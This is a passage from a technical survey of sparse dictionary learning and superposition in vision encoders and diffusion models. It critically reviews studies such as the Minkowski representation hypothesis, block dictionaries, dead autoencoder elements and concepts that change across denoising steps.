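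The transfer is therefore real, but training produced part of it by fitting image tokens to the text dictionary, so good reconstruction alone proves little. The correct labels and successful edits are better evidence, because the second part of the loss doesn't reward matching an image to the right concept. They show that a linear map can convert much of what an image encoder represents into directions that a language model already uses for words.

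Kravets and colleagues decomposed only the language model's activations, after the projector, so their results don't show that the encoder has the same features. The projector can also discard whatever has no counterpart in text, such as a texture nobody has named. The experiment doesn't test overcompleteness either, because the number of elements was fixed when the dictionary was trained on text, before it was applied to images.

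## Image features that do not behave as separate sparse directions

Every dictionary described so far gives each concept its own direction. If a layer holds many more features than dimensions in this way, the directions should be well spread out, because crowded directions interfere with one another. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues found that many of the directions they had learned from DINOv2 were crowded. The pattern led them to propose that an image token is a sum of mixtures rather than a sum of separate directions.

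They start from a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis that has superposition built in. A layer of width d satisfies it if every activation vector equals zD, where D is a list of c directions of length 1 and z holds the strength of each, and if

- c is much larger than d (the list is overcomplete);
- no two directions have a cosine larger in size than some small number ε (they are nearly perpendicular);
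- at most k entries of z differ from zero, with k much smaller than c (the code is sparse).

The definition sets no values for ε or k, so a real layer can only come closer to it or fall further short.

Two of the three conditions depend heavily on settings, since Fel and colleagues chose the dictionary size (32,000 elements for a width of 768) and the average number of active elements per token (8). The third, how well such a sparse code fits, was a measured result. The code explained more than 88% of the variance. Joseph and colleagues' dictionaries for CLIP had far more active elements, so a fit this sparse may not be typical of image networks.

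### The shape of the DINOv2 dictionary

Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and among 32,000 random directions, the pair that overlaps most has a cosine of roughly 0.2. Fel and colleagues searched for the most spread-out arrangement of 32,000 directions and found one whose maximum cosine is 0.066. Most pairs in the trained dictionary are nearly perpendicular, but a noticeable share overlap much more than random directions would.

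Some pairs of elements are almost exactly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts, or for vertical and horizontal lines. These pairs violate the condition on ε as much as possible, but they are consistent with superposition, because features that never appear together also end up in opposite directions in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. An opposite pair may also represent a single quantity, such as brightness, that needs two elements because activations can't be negative.

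The dictionary's singular values, which measure how strongly the elements spread along each dimension, fall off quickly, so the elements are concentrated in some dimensions and nearly absent from others. Fel and colleagues suggest that this may come from the activations, since training on squared error places more elements where the activations vary most. Their method adds to this effect because each element has to be an average of real activations and can't point outside the space they span. The image generator FLUX.1 also has unevenly spread activations, so an uneven dictionary trained on them may have the same cause.

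Three elements of the DINOv2 dictionary were active across the whole dataset, at low strength. They indicate whether a token lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture. In the early layers, a linear readout could recover a token's exact place in the grid, but this accuracy fell sharply after layer 8, and by the last layers position occupied only a plane. Position in DINOv2 is thus a dense, two-dimensional quantity that the dictionary represents with three elements.

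In the word experiments of Prieto and colleagues, features that occurred together had overlapping directions. Fel and colleagues looked for the same pattern by comparing how often two dictionary elements were active together with how similar their directions were. The correlation was 0.28, which accounts for only 8% of the variation, and even that may come from the method. The products of matching entries in the joint-activity and similarity tables add up to the total squared length of the reconstructed vectors, which is always positive. This pushes the correlation upwards for any network.

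Crowding is more closely related to how the elements are used. Fel and colleagues trained linear readouts for classification, segmentation and depth estimation, and selected the 100 elements that mattered most for each. The elements in each set were more similar to one another than randomly chosen elements were. The 50 most important for segmentation were all active along the outlines of objects.

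Classification relied partly on "Elsewhere" elements. One of these is active everywhere in a picture of a rabbit except on the rabbit, and becomes inactive if the rabbit is masked out. Labelling it a background detector from the patches where it is active would be wrong, because its activity depends on the rabbit.

### From attention heads to mixtures

The alternative starts from how a transformer builds its vectors. An attention head returns a weighted average of its value vectors, so its output lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The linear map that follows changes the vectors being averaged but not the weights. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, so the result is a sum of several weighted averages.

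Fel and colleagues generalise this into the Minkowski representation hypothesis, named after the operation of adding two shapes point by point. It says that a layer has a fixed list of archetypes, or typical examples, sorted into groups. For any one token, only a few groups are active, and each contributes a weighted average of its archetypes:

x = Σ (over active groups) Σ (over archetypes j in the group) zⱼaⱼ,

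where the weights zⱼ are never negative and sum to one within each group.

Suppose a layer with three dimensions has one group of archetypes for animals, rabbit (4, 0, 0) and fox (0, 4, 0), and another for colours, brown (0, 0, 3) and white (0, 0, −3). A token on a brown rabbit might be 75% rabbit and 25% fox, and 80% brown and 20% white. The animal part is then (3, 1, 0), the colour part is (0, 0, 1.8), and the token is their sum, (3, 1, 1.8).

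In this picture, a concept is a region. "Rabbit" covers the tokens near the rabbit archetype, such as those with a rabbit weight above one half. The region is bounded because a weight can't exceed 1. Adding 4 units of the rabbit direction to the token gives (7, 1, 1.8), which no mixture can produce. Moving its animal part all the way to the rabbit archetype gives (4, 0, 1.8). Fel and colleagues suggest this is why steering often stops helping, or backfires, at high strengths.

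The argument from attention doesn't fully support the hypothesis. A head averages values computed from the current image, so the corners change between images, but the hypothesis requires a fixed set of corners for all images. Every head also contributes to every token, so the argument doesn't explain why only a few groups should be active.

DINOv2's training gives another reason to expect archetypes, since it scores images and hidden patches against lists of 128,000 learned prototypes. Diffusion models have no such prototypes, but the argument from attention still applies to them. In Stable Diffusion's cross-attention, for example, the corners for each head are the value vectors of the prompt's tokens.

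This argument also applies to language models, so it doesn't explain why images would be different. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoder-as-a-Probe* that the yellow of a banana varies from one photograph to another, whereas the word "yellow" always enters a language model as the same vector. They adopt the mixture view and assume that a single linear projection can extract a whole type of attribute, such as colour.

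That projection comes from a linear function of the image tokens that approximates how a visual question-answering model answers "Which word best describes the color of this object?" For colours missing from the examples used to build it, the projection gave the right name 51% of the time in a test with 27 colours. Comparing image tokens with word vectors gave 26%, and the full model gave 72%. Colours therefore seem to share a subspace, but the result doesn't show whether they are mixtures within it or ordinary directions.

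### Three tests, and a limit on any test

Fel and colleagues give three pieces of evidence for their hypothesis, which they describe as preliminary and compatible with other explanations.

A straight line between two tokens soon moved away from all real tokens, while a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to them. The second result is expected, because that path is made of real tokens. The first is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. A sum of convex shapes is itself convex, so a straight line between two tokens that use the same groups should stay inside the shape. The result fits only if the tokens use different groups or if real tokens fill just part of the shape.

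Another test used archetypal analysis, which describes every token as a weighted average of a few archetypes. With 10 archetypes per image, it reconstructed tokens as well as the sparse autoencoder, despite being much more constrained. However, each set of archetypes only had to fit one image, while the autoencoder used the same dictionary for all images.

Archetypal analysis also has only one group, so its success can't show that there are several. In the example above, a single group with the four combinations as corners could describe the token as 60% brown rabbit, 15% white rabbit, 20% brown fox and 5% white fox. This gives exactly (3, 1, 1.8), though no corner stands for "rabbit" or "brown" alone. Ten animals and ten colours would need 100 corners instead of 20. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, prove that under fairly general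 conditions such corners stay a fixed distance away from the separate shapes, however many there are.

In the remaining test, Fel and colleagues clustered the archetypes by how often they were active together. When they sorted the table by cluster, it showed blocks. Sorting by cluster tends to make blocks appear in any table, so this is the weakest of the three tests.

Better tests on the same activations would not fully settle the matter, because different groups can produce exactly the same shape. A regular hexagon, for example, is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles. A layer whose activations fill a hexagon could therefore have three groups of two archetypes or two groups of three. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers to tell such cases apart.

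### How a sparse autoencoder covers a region

A sparse autoencoder can fit a layer of mixtures well, so good reconstruction doesn't count against the hypothesis. In the example, the animal part always lies on the line between rabbit (4, 0, 0) and fox (0, 4, 0). If two elements may be active for this part, the rabbit and fox directions describe every mixture exactly. If only one may be active, the dictionary needs directions in between, such as (0.95, 0.32, 0) for the token above.

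The table shows the worst error on that line when one element is active, for elements spaced at equal angles.

| Elements between rabbit and fox, including both ends | Worst squared error | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 91 | 0.001 | above 0.999 |

Each extra element improves the fit, so nothing in the data naturally limits the dictionary's size. A person would probably find each element meaningful, since one would respond to rabbits and another to rabbits that look slightly like foxes. Yet the dictionary would use 91 elements to describe a line that lies in a plane. Neighbouring elements would also overlap almost completely, which is one way the crowding seen in DINOv2 could arise.

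Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold, which is a curved shape such as a loop or sheet. In capture, a small fixed group of elements spans the whole shape. In shattering, each element covers its own patch. In dilution, many redundant elements overlap without forming a compact group.

They tested this on artificial vectors of width 128, each the sum of four shapes drawn from a set of 48 that included circles, spheres and spirals. Autoencoders with 512 elements came closest to capture when about four elements were active at a time. Fewer active elements led to shattering, and more led to dilution. By the paper's dimension counts, with a line segment counted as one dimension, the 48 shapes need about 126 dimensions in total. They would just fit into 128 without superposition, although the dictionary had four times as many elements as dimensions.

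In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, dictionaries of five types all showed dilution. In a typical case, calendar years, some elements responded to a particular last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others represented the decade. Dictionaries trained in different ways had different elements but agreed closely on the overall shape of each manifold. A curve can be divided into pieces in many equally good ways, so dictionaries can be unstable without having failed to find the right list.

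### Blocks instead of single directions

If concepts are regions, a dictionary could use regions as its units. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does this by grouping dictionary elements into blocks. The autoencoder computes the length of each block's activation vector, keeps the few blocks with the greatest lengths and sets the others to zero. Activations within the remaining blocks can take any value, positive or negative. A block's length measures how strongly its concept is present, and its individual activations give the token's position within the region.

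On artificial sums of known shapes, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. A method from *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which divides the activation space of language models into regions, each with its own few directions of variation, recovered only 38% because it treats each vector as coming from one region. Adding up the regions' contributions raised this to 88%. Adding contributions clearly matters when the data are sums, but the data in this test were built that way.

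For DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, nobody knows the true shapes. Fel and colleagues instead counted the bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a fixed accuracy, including the list of active units, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks save bits mainly by shortening the list of active units, but larger blocks have more values to transmit. Naming 8 active blocks out of 10,000 takes about 91 bits, whereas naming 24 separate elements out of 30,000 takes about 278. Blocks of two to four elements gave the shortest descriptions, and single directions did worse at every dictionary size and sparsity. Blocks with up to 16 elements available used about three dimensions on average.

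In InceptionV1, Gorton's dictionary found curve detectors for orientations that no neuron covered, and these looked like extra features. However, a single block responded to curves of every orientation. Three cyclic patterns, which complete one, two and three cycles as the curve turns through 360 degrees, accounted for 89% of the block's variation. Each pattern takes two dimensions, so about six dimensions account for most of the family, however many detectors it is divided into. This supports the simpler explanation of the extra detectors, which doesn't need superposition.

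Some blocks also tracked lighting. The team rendered twelve three-dimensional models under a moving simulated sun and found one block that followed the brightness of the scene and another that followed the amount of shadow. Both responded the same way whichever object was in the picture.

They then trained a block dictionary on the image generator SDXL. Using a prompt for a pretzel, they held the pretzel block at different positions during four denoising steps, and the pretzel changed with the position. For hats, men and coffee, neighbouring positions produced similar pictures, although the two axes of the steering grid had no clear meaning. These few examples show that later layers respond to a position within a block, but not how often such control works.

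### Regions can be in superposition too

A paper can report manifolds "in superposition" without showing that they need more dimensions than the layer has. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) uses the word for any layer in which the representations of different concepts are added together. By that definition, the brown rabbit is in superposition even if animals and colours have separate dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues use the stricter sense, in which the dimensions of all the regions total more than the layer's width.

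Modell's method can find one such region when the concept is known in advance. It takes activations labelled with a quantity and searches for all the functions of that quantity that a linear readout can predict, which together give the shape of the curve. For the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books in the language model Llama 2 7B, the curve separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Moving an activation along the curve changed the release year the model gave, so the model uses the curve. But studying one quantity at a time can't show whether all the quantities together need more dimensions than the model's width provides.

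Superposition is compatible with concepts that each occupy several dimensions. If every concept took three dimensions, a layer of width 768 could hold 256 of them without overlap. Any more would have to overlap, but they would interfere little as long as few were active at once, as with single directions. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, there are many more archetypes than dimensions, but that alone doesn't imply superposition, since a thousand archetypes can lie on one circle in a plane.

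A layer may also contain both features that behave as separate sparse directions and features that do not. Blocks in DINOv3 average three dimensions, but the number varies from block to block. In DINOv2, position is a dense plane alongside thousands of elements that are rarely active. Fel and colleagues call the mixture of manifolds in *Structuring Sparsity* a model and "not the last word", and they expect language and video to need other kinds of unit.

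## Sparse dictionaries inside diffusion models

Surkov and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary for each of four transformer blocks in SDXL Turbo. Each dictionary has 5,120 elements, compared with a block width of 1,280. Comparing the dictionaries shows what each block contributes to an image.

### Composition, detail and style in SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo's U-Net has 11 blocks that use cross-attention to pass information from the prompt to image positions. To find the most influential ones, Surkov and colleagues generated images from five prompts, leaving out one block's contribution at a time. Removing one block in the downsampling half changed the framing and the size and orientation of objects. Removing one in the upsampling half seemed to take away most of the colour and texture. Users of the model already knew these two as the composition block and the style block. The team also kept the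 middle block, whose removal had subtle effects that were hard to describe, and a second block in the upsampling half, whose removal took away local detail but left the layout mostly intact.

The dictionaries largely fit these roles. One test prompt asked for a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In the composition block, the most active elements responded to the sloth, the tuxedo and the party decorations. Those in the detail block responded to collars, suit buttons, an animal's lower jaw and the top of a tent, and those in the style block responded to light, shadow and animal hair. In the middle block, several elements responded to one side of a face or to the picture's border, and one had no clear meaning.

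Surkov and colleagues also tested the blocks' roles on larger samples. They switched on single elements while generating from an empty prompt, then used CLIP to compare each result with the word "texture". Pictures from the style block scored 0.20 on average, slightly above real photographs of textures (0.18), while those from the middle block scored 0.14 and random pictures 0.13. Areas that activated a style element were also more uniform in colour than areas that activated elements of the other three blocks.

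To measure how specific the elements are, the team took ten pictures that strongly activated an element and averaged the CLIP similarity between them. Random pairs of pictures score 0.57, and pictures made from the same prompt score 0.89. In the composition block, elements averaged 0.76 and neurons averaged 0.65. The difference was small in the middle block, where elements averaged 0.70 and neurons 0.67.

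For the composition block, GPT-4o wrote a label for each element, such as "Spectator Seating in Sporting Venues". The team then generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each label. The element was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for a random baseline. In the other 40%, the label may have been imprecise or the picture may not have followed its prompt, but some elements may also fail to respond to part of what their label describes.

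Surkov and colleagues tentatively suggest that the composition block first settles the layout, the middle block adds abstract information, the detail block builds on both, and the style block then fills in colour and texture. Their dictionaries don't show how an element in one block leads to an element in the next. *DifFRACT* (2026) points out that a link that crosses an MLP passes through the MLP's nonlinearity, so researchers have to estimate it separately for every input.

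### How many elements are active at once

The SDXL Turbo dictionaries that Surkov and colleagues consider their best have 160 elements active on each vector, an eighth of the vector's width. The DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues averages 8 active elements at a width of 768, about one hundredth. If the active elements were equally strong, the √(k/m) rule would give a typical interference of 0.35 in SDXL Turbo and 0.10 in DINOv2.

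The experimenters chose both numbers, so comparing them is not very informative without a measure of how good the fit is. The table gives the explained variance when fewer elements are active, for dictionaries of 640 elements (half the width) and 5,120 elements.

| Block | 10 active, 640 elements | 10 active, 5,120 elements | 20 active, 640 elements | 20 active, 5,120 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
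| Composition | 62.8% | 73.7% | 69.9% | 78.8% |
| Middle | 51.5% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 66.5% |
| Detail | 52.5% | 64.2% | 60.9% | 70.6% |
| Style | 58.7% | 67.1% | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Even with 20 active elements, the larger diffusion dictionaries explained less than the 88% that the DINOv2 dictionary reached with 8. Part of the gap may come from dictionary size, since the DINOv2 dictionary has about 42 elements per dimension and the larger diffusion dictionaries have 4. But in the table, making the dictionaries eight times larger added only 7 to 12 points, about as much as doubling the number of active elements, so a larger dictionary alone would probably not have closed the gap.

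Position may be one reason for the density. SDXL Turbo receives no explicit signal about where in the picture a vector lies, yet linear readouts trained on the input to each block recovered the position with 96% to 99% accuracy. Each vector therefore carries position as well as content, and some elements respond to particular locations, such as the right part of the picture.

The gain from the larger dictionaries is weak evidence that features outnumber dimensions. A dictionary of 640 elements can't span 1,280 dimensions, so a larger one would fit better even if the layer had no more features than dimensions. The published results don't include the informative comparison, which would start from 1,280 elements. None of the 5,120 elements was dead, but with a fixed dictionary size, this mostly shows that training worked.

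The study's support for the other claims is uneven. The elements' specificity is evidence for linear features, at least in the composition, detail and style blocks. Ten active elements capture more than half of the variance in every block, but the better fits need many more. Most of the activation pictures come from earlier dictionaries with 10 active elements, so they illustrate the strongest part of each vector but don't show whether the other 150 elements are as easy to interpret. The specificity scores also don't show whether a second training run would find the same directions. Surkov and colleagues do have causal evidence that the model uses the elements, since moving elements between pictures edited them more effectively than moving neurons in eight of nine categories.

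### Unevenly spread variance in FLUX.1

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* applied the method to FLUX.1, a joint-attention transformer with 12 billion parameters. Most of the experiments use FLUX.1 Schnell, which can generate a picture in one step, and record the residual stream of image tokens at layer 18, about halfway through the model's parameters. The activations come only from the pure-noise step. Because the model can finish in one step, these activations must carry much of the information about the final picture, but they may differ from activations at later steps of a longer run.

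Ordinary training left fewer than 1,000 dictionary elements alive, probably because most of the layer's variance lies in a few dozen directions, a far more uneven spread than the team would expect in a language model. These directions also line up with individual coordinates of the activation vector. The team suggests they may carry the model's encoding of noise, positional information, or a CLIP embedding, but didn't test which.

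Uneven variance matters because the reconstruction loss determines what a dictionary represents, according to Yeung and colleagues. Suppose a layer has one direction for lighting with a standard deviation of 10 and another for fur with a standard deviation of 1. Their variances are 100 and 1, so a dictionary that captures only lighting explains 99% of the total variance. An element for fur would explain only the remaining 1%, and it would compete with further elements for lighting.

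Whitening removes this imbalance. The team subtracted the mean from the activations, rotated them so that their main directions of variation became separate coordinates, and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation. Lighting and fur then count equally, and leaving out fur loses half of the explained variance. After whitening, fewer than 30% of the elements were dead, down from more than 99%.

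Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain in more detail how elements die. The encoder multiplies an activation x by an element's reading direction w. If μ is the average activation, this product splits into two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

The first part is the same for every token, and it outweighs the second part when some positions of the vector hold large, nearly constant values. Elements that point away from μ then give negative values on every token and never activate, while TopK always selects those that point towards it. Elements that don't activate receive no training signal, so most of them are stuck before training begins.

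Simon and colleagues measure the severity with γ, the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. With 100,000 tokens, the share of elements that start out negative on every token is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. This share is almost zero at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15. TopK leaves more elements dead. With 64 active elements out of 8,192, their formula gives about 98% dead at γ = 15. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the initial TopK death rate with a rank correlation of 0.89. Language models had few dead elements, while vision and biology models tended to have more.

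Subtracting the mean removes this cause of dead elements. In AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure, it cut the share of elements dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. A second cause remains in some layers, where variance lies in so few directions that TopK never selects most elements. Whitening removes this second cause too.

The activations of FLUX.1 clearly have the second problem and may also have the first. In other experiments, the FLUX.1 team subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation without the rotation, which worked about as well as including it. This would be expected if the directions with the most variance line up with individual positions, but it also means that the results don't separate the two causes. Surkov and colleagues found no dead elements in SDXL Turbo, perhaps because they recorded only what a block adds, while the residual stream also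 contains everything that earlier blocks added. The two studies also used different networks, so the choice of activations may not fully explain the difference.

### Live elements and the width of FLUX.1

Surkov and colleagues, who also trained a small dictionary on FLUX.1 Schnell, report that layer 18 has 3,072 dimensions. The unwhitened dictionaries had fewer than 1,000 live elements, or less than one for every three dimensions, so they weren't overcomplete in practice.

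The whitened dictionary that the team scored for interpretability had 64,000 elements. If fewer than 30% of them were dead, at least 44,800 were alive, or almost 15 per dimension. The layer is the same in both cases, so the number of live elements depends heavily on how the experimenter scales the data, and neither number measures how many features the network has.

The small number isn't evidence against superposition either. The dictionary's elements were crowded into the few dozen directions that hold most of the variance. If there were 50 such directions and 900 live elements, there would be 18 elements per direction. Superposition within that small space could produce this crowding, but so could a few continuous quantities, such as position or noise level, because a dictionary covers them with many overlapping elements.

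A drawback of whitening is that it gives low-variance directions the same weight as high-variance ones. Some low-variance directions may be noise that no later layer uses, but others may be important because a later layer can amplify a small signal. Reconstruction error doesn't distinguish between them, so testing what the elements respond to and how they change the image matters more here than the fit.

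### What the elements of FLUX.1 respond to

The team used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to automatically score the interpretability of elements from the whitened dictionary, elements from a dictionary that ITDA built from stored activations, and neurons of an MLP in the same network. One call took pictures with an element's or neuron's activations painted in blue and generated a description of the common pattern. Another call took a single picture and classified whether the description fitted it.

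The two dictionaries scored about the same, and both beat the neurons overall, though several neurons scored very high and responded to connected areas of the picture with a fixed meaning. ITDA also reconstructed the activations better than a sparse autoencoder of similar size, although it had done no better than autoencoders on language models.

Although the two methods scored similarly, the team noticed by inspection that ITDA elements mostly responded to general properties such as colours, textures and regions, whereas the sparse autoencoder's responded to concrete things such as hats and faces. The judge can't distinguish precise descriptions of colours from those of objects, and the team warns that its pipeline may give higher scores to simple properties like colour. The scores are also based on the pictures that activate each element most strongly, so they provide little information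 about weak activations, where elements in language models were often muddled.

Steering by adding an element's direction to part of the picture often produced what the element responds to, if the prompt was already related to it. An element for anime style changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". The team steered only the first five of seven denoising steps because steering all seven caused visible artifacts. Subtracting a direction removed only small details and needed more complex prompts. The team suggests that a layer's features may be specific to certain kinds of picture, so a direction has little effect when earlier layers haven't built a suitable context.

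This is positive but conditional evidence that the network uses the features. A direction that works only in some contexts is also hard to reconcile with the strong form of the linear hypothesis. The weak form still holds up, since many elements have a recognisable meaning. When two dictionaries fit well and score alike but contain different kinds of element, it is difficult to say that either has recovered the network's own features.

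### Good reconstruction with few elements in use

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the training recipe matters by training 150 dictionaries on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. For each of five layers per model, it trained one dictionary for each combination of three sparsity rules (an L1 penalty, TopK and JumpReLU) and five ways of preparing the activations. Every dictionary had 18,432 elements, 16 for each of the 1,152 activation dimensions.

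They counted an element as in use if it had been active in the last 256,000 training tokens. The table shows six of the dictionaries, with the number of elements in use calculated from the published percentages. "Centred" means that training started with the decoder's offset at the average activation instead of zero.

| Generator and layer | Dictionary | Active per token | Explained variance | Elements in use |
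|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro, layer 2 | JumpReLU, not centred | 51 | 99.93% | about 55 |
| Nitro, layer 2 | TopK, not centred | 64 | 99.97% | about 280 |
| Nitro, layer 26 | JumpReLU, not centred | 118 | 93.6% | about 280 |
| Nitro, layer 26 | TopK, centred | 64 | 94.5% | about 18,400 |
| SANA, layer 20 | L1, not centred | 91 | 86.6% | about 4,400 |
| SANA, layer 20 | L1, centred | 80 | 86.4% | about 18,400 |

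In the first row, the most extreme, nearly all the elements in use were active on a typical token, so the code was sparse only because the rest of the dictionary went unused. In the second row, about 280 elements were enough for 99.97%. That is a quarter of the layer's width, so a dictionary of that size can't be overcomplete.

The explained variance figures need care because Xu and colleagues pool all the numbers in the activation vectors when calculating them. Their baseline guesses the same number for every position in the vector, whereas the usual baseline guesses the average activation vector. Constant offsets that differ between positions therefore count as variance. If such offsets made up 99% of the pooled variance, a dictionary that returned the same average vector for every token would score 99%. Early layers with large offsets could reach 99.9% even if the dictionary captured little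 of what changes from one token to another.

The rows for layer 26 of Nitro are less extreme and more informative, since they compare two dictionaries for the same layer with similar scores. The larger dictionary used about 65 times as many elements and explained less than one point more of the variance, but it needed only about half as many active at once. Superposition would produce this tradeoff, because a long list of specific features allows a shorter description of each token. A dictionary that stores common combinations as single elements would also produce it, so the scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

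Centring raised the share of dictionary elements in use in every matched comparison. In layer 20 of SANA-Sprint, it raised the share for an L1 dictionary from 24% to nearly 100% and barely changed the explained variance. Centred TopK dictionaries had a median of about 99% of their elements in use. Simon and colleagues' account predicts this effect, and Xu and colleagues cite that account as their reason for trying centring.

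A dictionary can use many elements that people can't interpret. Xu and colleagues sampled 184 elements from each dictionary and counted how many were active in at least 64 of 1,000 pictures, enough to show what the element responds to. The median share was 75% for mean-centred TopK dictionaries and 6% for mean-centred JumpReLU dictionaries. Among the elements that passed, the patches for each element were about equally alike in both groups (0.225 and 0.234), so reporting only the quality of those elements would hide that most JumpReLU elements failed.

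However, an element for giraffes would fail this test unless giraffes appeared in more than 6% of the pictures. Rare features are the most likely to share dimensions, so a low score may partly reflect rare features that the test can't detect.

In all 30 matched comparisons, dictionaries for layer 26 explained less variance than those for layer 2 and used a larger share of their elements. Later layers may represent rarer and more varied things, as Elhage and colleagues suggested for InceptionV1, but a smaller offset in the later layers would also produce both differences.

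The survey shows that a dictionary's nominal size can greatly overstate its overcompleteness. Dictionaries with a nominal 16 elements per dimension had anywhere from 0.05 to 16 in practice. The survey also weakens the case for sparsity in early layers, where some dictionaries kept almost all their live elements on at once. Xu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they cannot show whether retraining would recover the same directions. They found that a single element chosen by a text query could move part of a picture towards the requested look, and that the dictionaries with the fewest well-supported elements did this worst.

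### Layers and architectures compared

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) used dictionaries and simple classifiers to examine how a U-Net and a transformer arrange information differently. They passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a little noise added and an empty prompt, so the activations describe how the network processes an existing picture. They then averaged each layer's activations over all image positions and trained a TopK dictionary on these averages. The dictionary had 81,920 elements, 64 times the activation width, with 32 active at a time.

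In photographs of pets, dictionary elements for the middle of the U-Net grouped animals by their position in the frame. Elements for the second decoder stage grouped animals by breed, and those for the third grouped textures such as grass. This order agrees with what Surkov and colleagues found in SDXL Turbo, where local detail comes before texture and colour.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect by taking the ten pictures that most activate an element and computing the standard deviation of their category numbers. Zero means all ten show the same category. They also trained a classifier on each layer's activations without the dictionary. The second collection in the table, Caltech-101, contains photographs of very different objects, such as elephants and sailing ships.

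| Layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Label spread, pets | Classifier accuracy, pets | Label spread, Caltech-101 | Classifier accuracy, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 9.48 | 70.0% | 9.35 | 87.6% |
| Enlarging half, first stage | 9.90 | 73.3% | 15.65 | 86.5% |
| Enlarging half, second stage | 8.59 | 88.6% | 21.33 | 87.7% |
| Enlarging half, third stage | 9.67 | 81.6% | 25.61 | 81.1% |

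The spread for pets is hardly better than chance. The collection has 37 breeds, and if they were numbered from 1 to 37 and equally common, ten random pictures would have a spread of about 10 to 10.5. A typical element in the best layer therefore mixes many breeds, and the paper's clean examples are unusual. Category numbers are also a poor scale for similarity, since breeds 3 and 4 are no more alike than breeds 3 and 30.

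The classifiers are more reliable. They confirm that the second stage of the upsampling half distinguishes breeds best. On Caltech-101, they show that the middle and the second stage are about equally informative, although their label spreads differ by more than a factor of two. The dictionary score measures whether a category lies along a single element of the averaged vector, but a layer can encode the category in other ways.

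In Peebles and Xie's transformer, the middle blocks gave the most breed-specific elements. Block 14 had the lowest spread of the five blocks tested, at 9.05, and a classifier trained on it matched the best U-Net layer at 88.6%. Kim and colleagues found no elements that grouped pictures by the placement of the animal, although they had found some in the middle of the U-Net. They suggest that a transformer has less built-in bias towards spatial structure than a convolutional network. As further evidence, they mapped the three main directions of variation at each position. The map followed objects clearly in parts of the U-Net but blended together in the transformer. Three directions are a small part of a layer of width 1,152, so the transformer may well hold spatial detail in the others.

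*Revelio* offers the least evidence on whether features outnumber dimensions. The pet collection has only about 7,400 photographs, so the dictionary had roughly eleven elements per photograph, enough that it could nearly memorise them. Averaging over positions also produces a vector that the network never computes, so the 32 active elements describe a whole picture and don't show how many features are active at one position. The classifiers give good evidence that these layers contain category information that is easy to read out, but they don't show that this information lies along the dictionary's directions or that the generator relies on it to make a picture.

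## Features across the denoising steps

Most of the dictionaries in the previous section describe a single denoising step. Surkov and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on one-step generation. But many generators run the same network 20 to 50 times per picture, and its input changes from mostly noise to mostly image. With a = 0.01 in the mixing formula, the input is 0.1 times the image plus 0.995 times the noise. With a = 0.99, the two weights swap.

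A diffusion model's features may change across denoising steps, a problem language models don't have because they always read clean text. Some features may exist only at certain steps. For example, there is no fur texture to represent while the picture is still noise. A direction may also mean one thing early and another late, in which case a dictionary trained on all steps together would mix several codes. The average activation can also shift. If it goes from +10 along some direction at the first step to −10 at the last and averages 0 overall, subtracting the overall average, the usual remedy for dead elements, would leave an offset of magnitude 10 at both ends.

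### Layout first, style later

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, avoided the mixing by training a separate dictionary for each step. They ran Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 50 steps and recorded what each of three cross-attention blocks in and around the middle of the U-Net added at the first step, halfway through and at the last step. Each dictionary had 5,120 elements for activations of width 1,280, with 10 or 20 elements active at a time.

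To label the elements, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used detection and segmentation models to outline the objects in them. An element received an object's name if the intersection over union of its active area and the object's outline met a threshold of 0.5. Intersection over union is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

They then used the labels to predict where each object in a new prompt would appear in the finished picture. At the first step, predictions from the middle block's elements had an average overlap of about 0.26 with automatically generated outlines of the objects, although the network's input was pure noise and its first estimate of the picture showed nothing recognisable. The overlap rose until the halfway point and then levelled off, partly because the outlines were sometimes less accurate than the predictions.

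An overlap of 0.26 is modest, since a prediction covering the whole frame would score 0.25 for an object that fills a quarter of the picture. Changing the elements during generation gives better evidence that the first steps settle the layout. To move an object, Tinaz and colleagues added its elements in one quarter of the picture and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added one element, such as one for a cartoon look, at every position. A style edit counted as a success if CLIP rated the new picture more similar to the words attached to the element. All the edits in the table used the middle block.

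| | Early steps | Middle steps | Final steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance with 20 active elements | 63.3% | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| Object ended up in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
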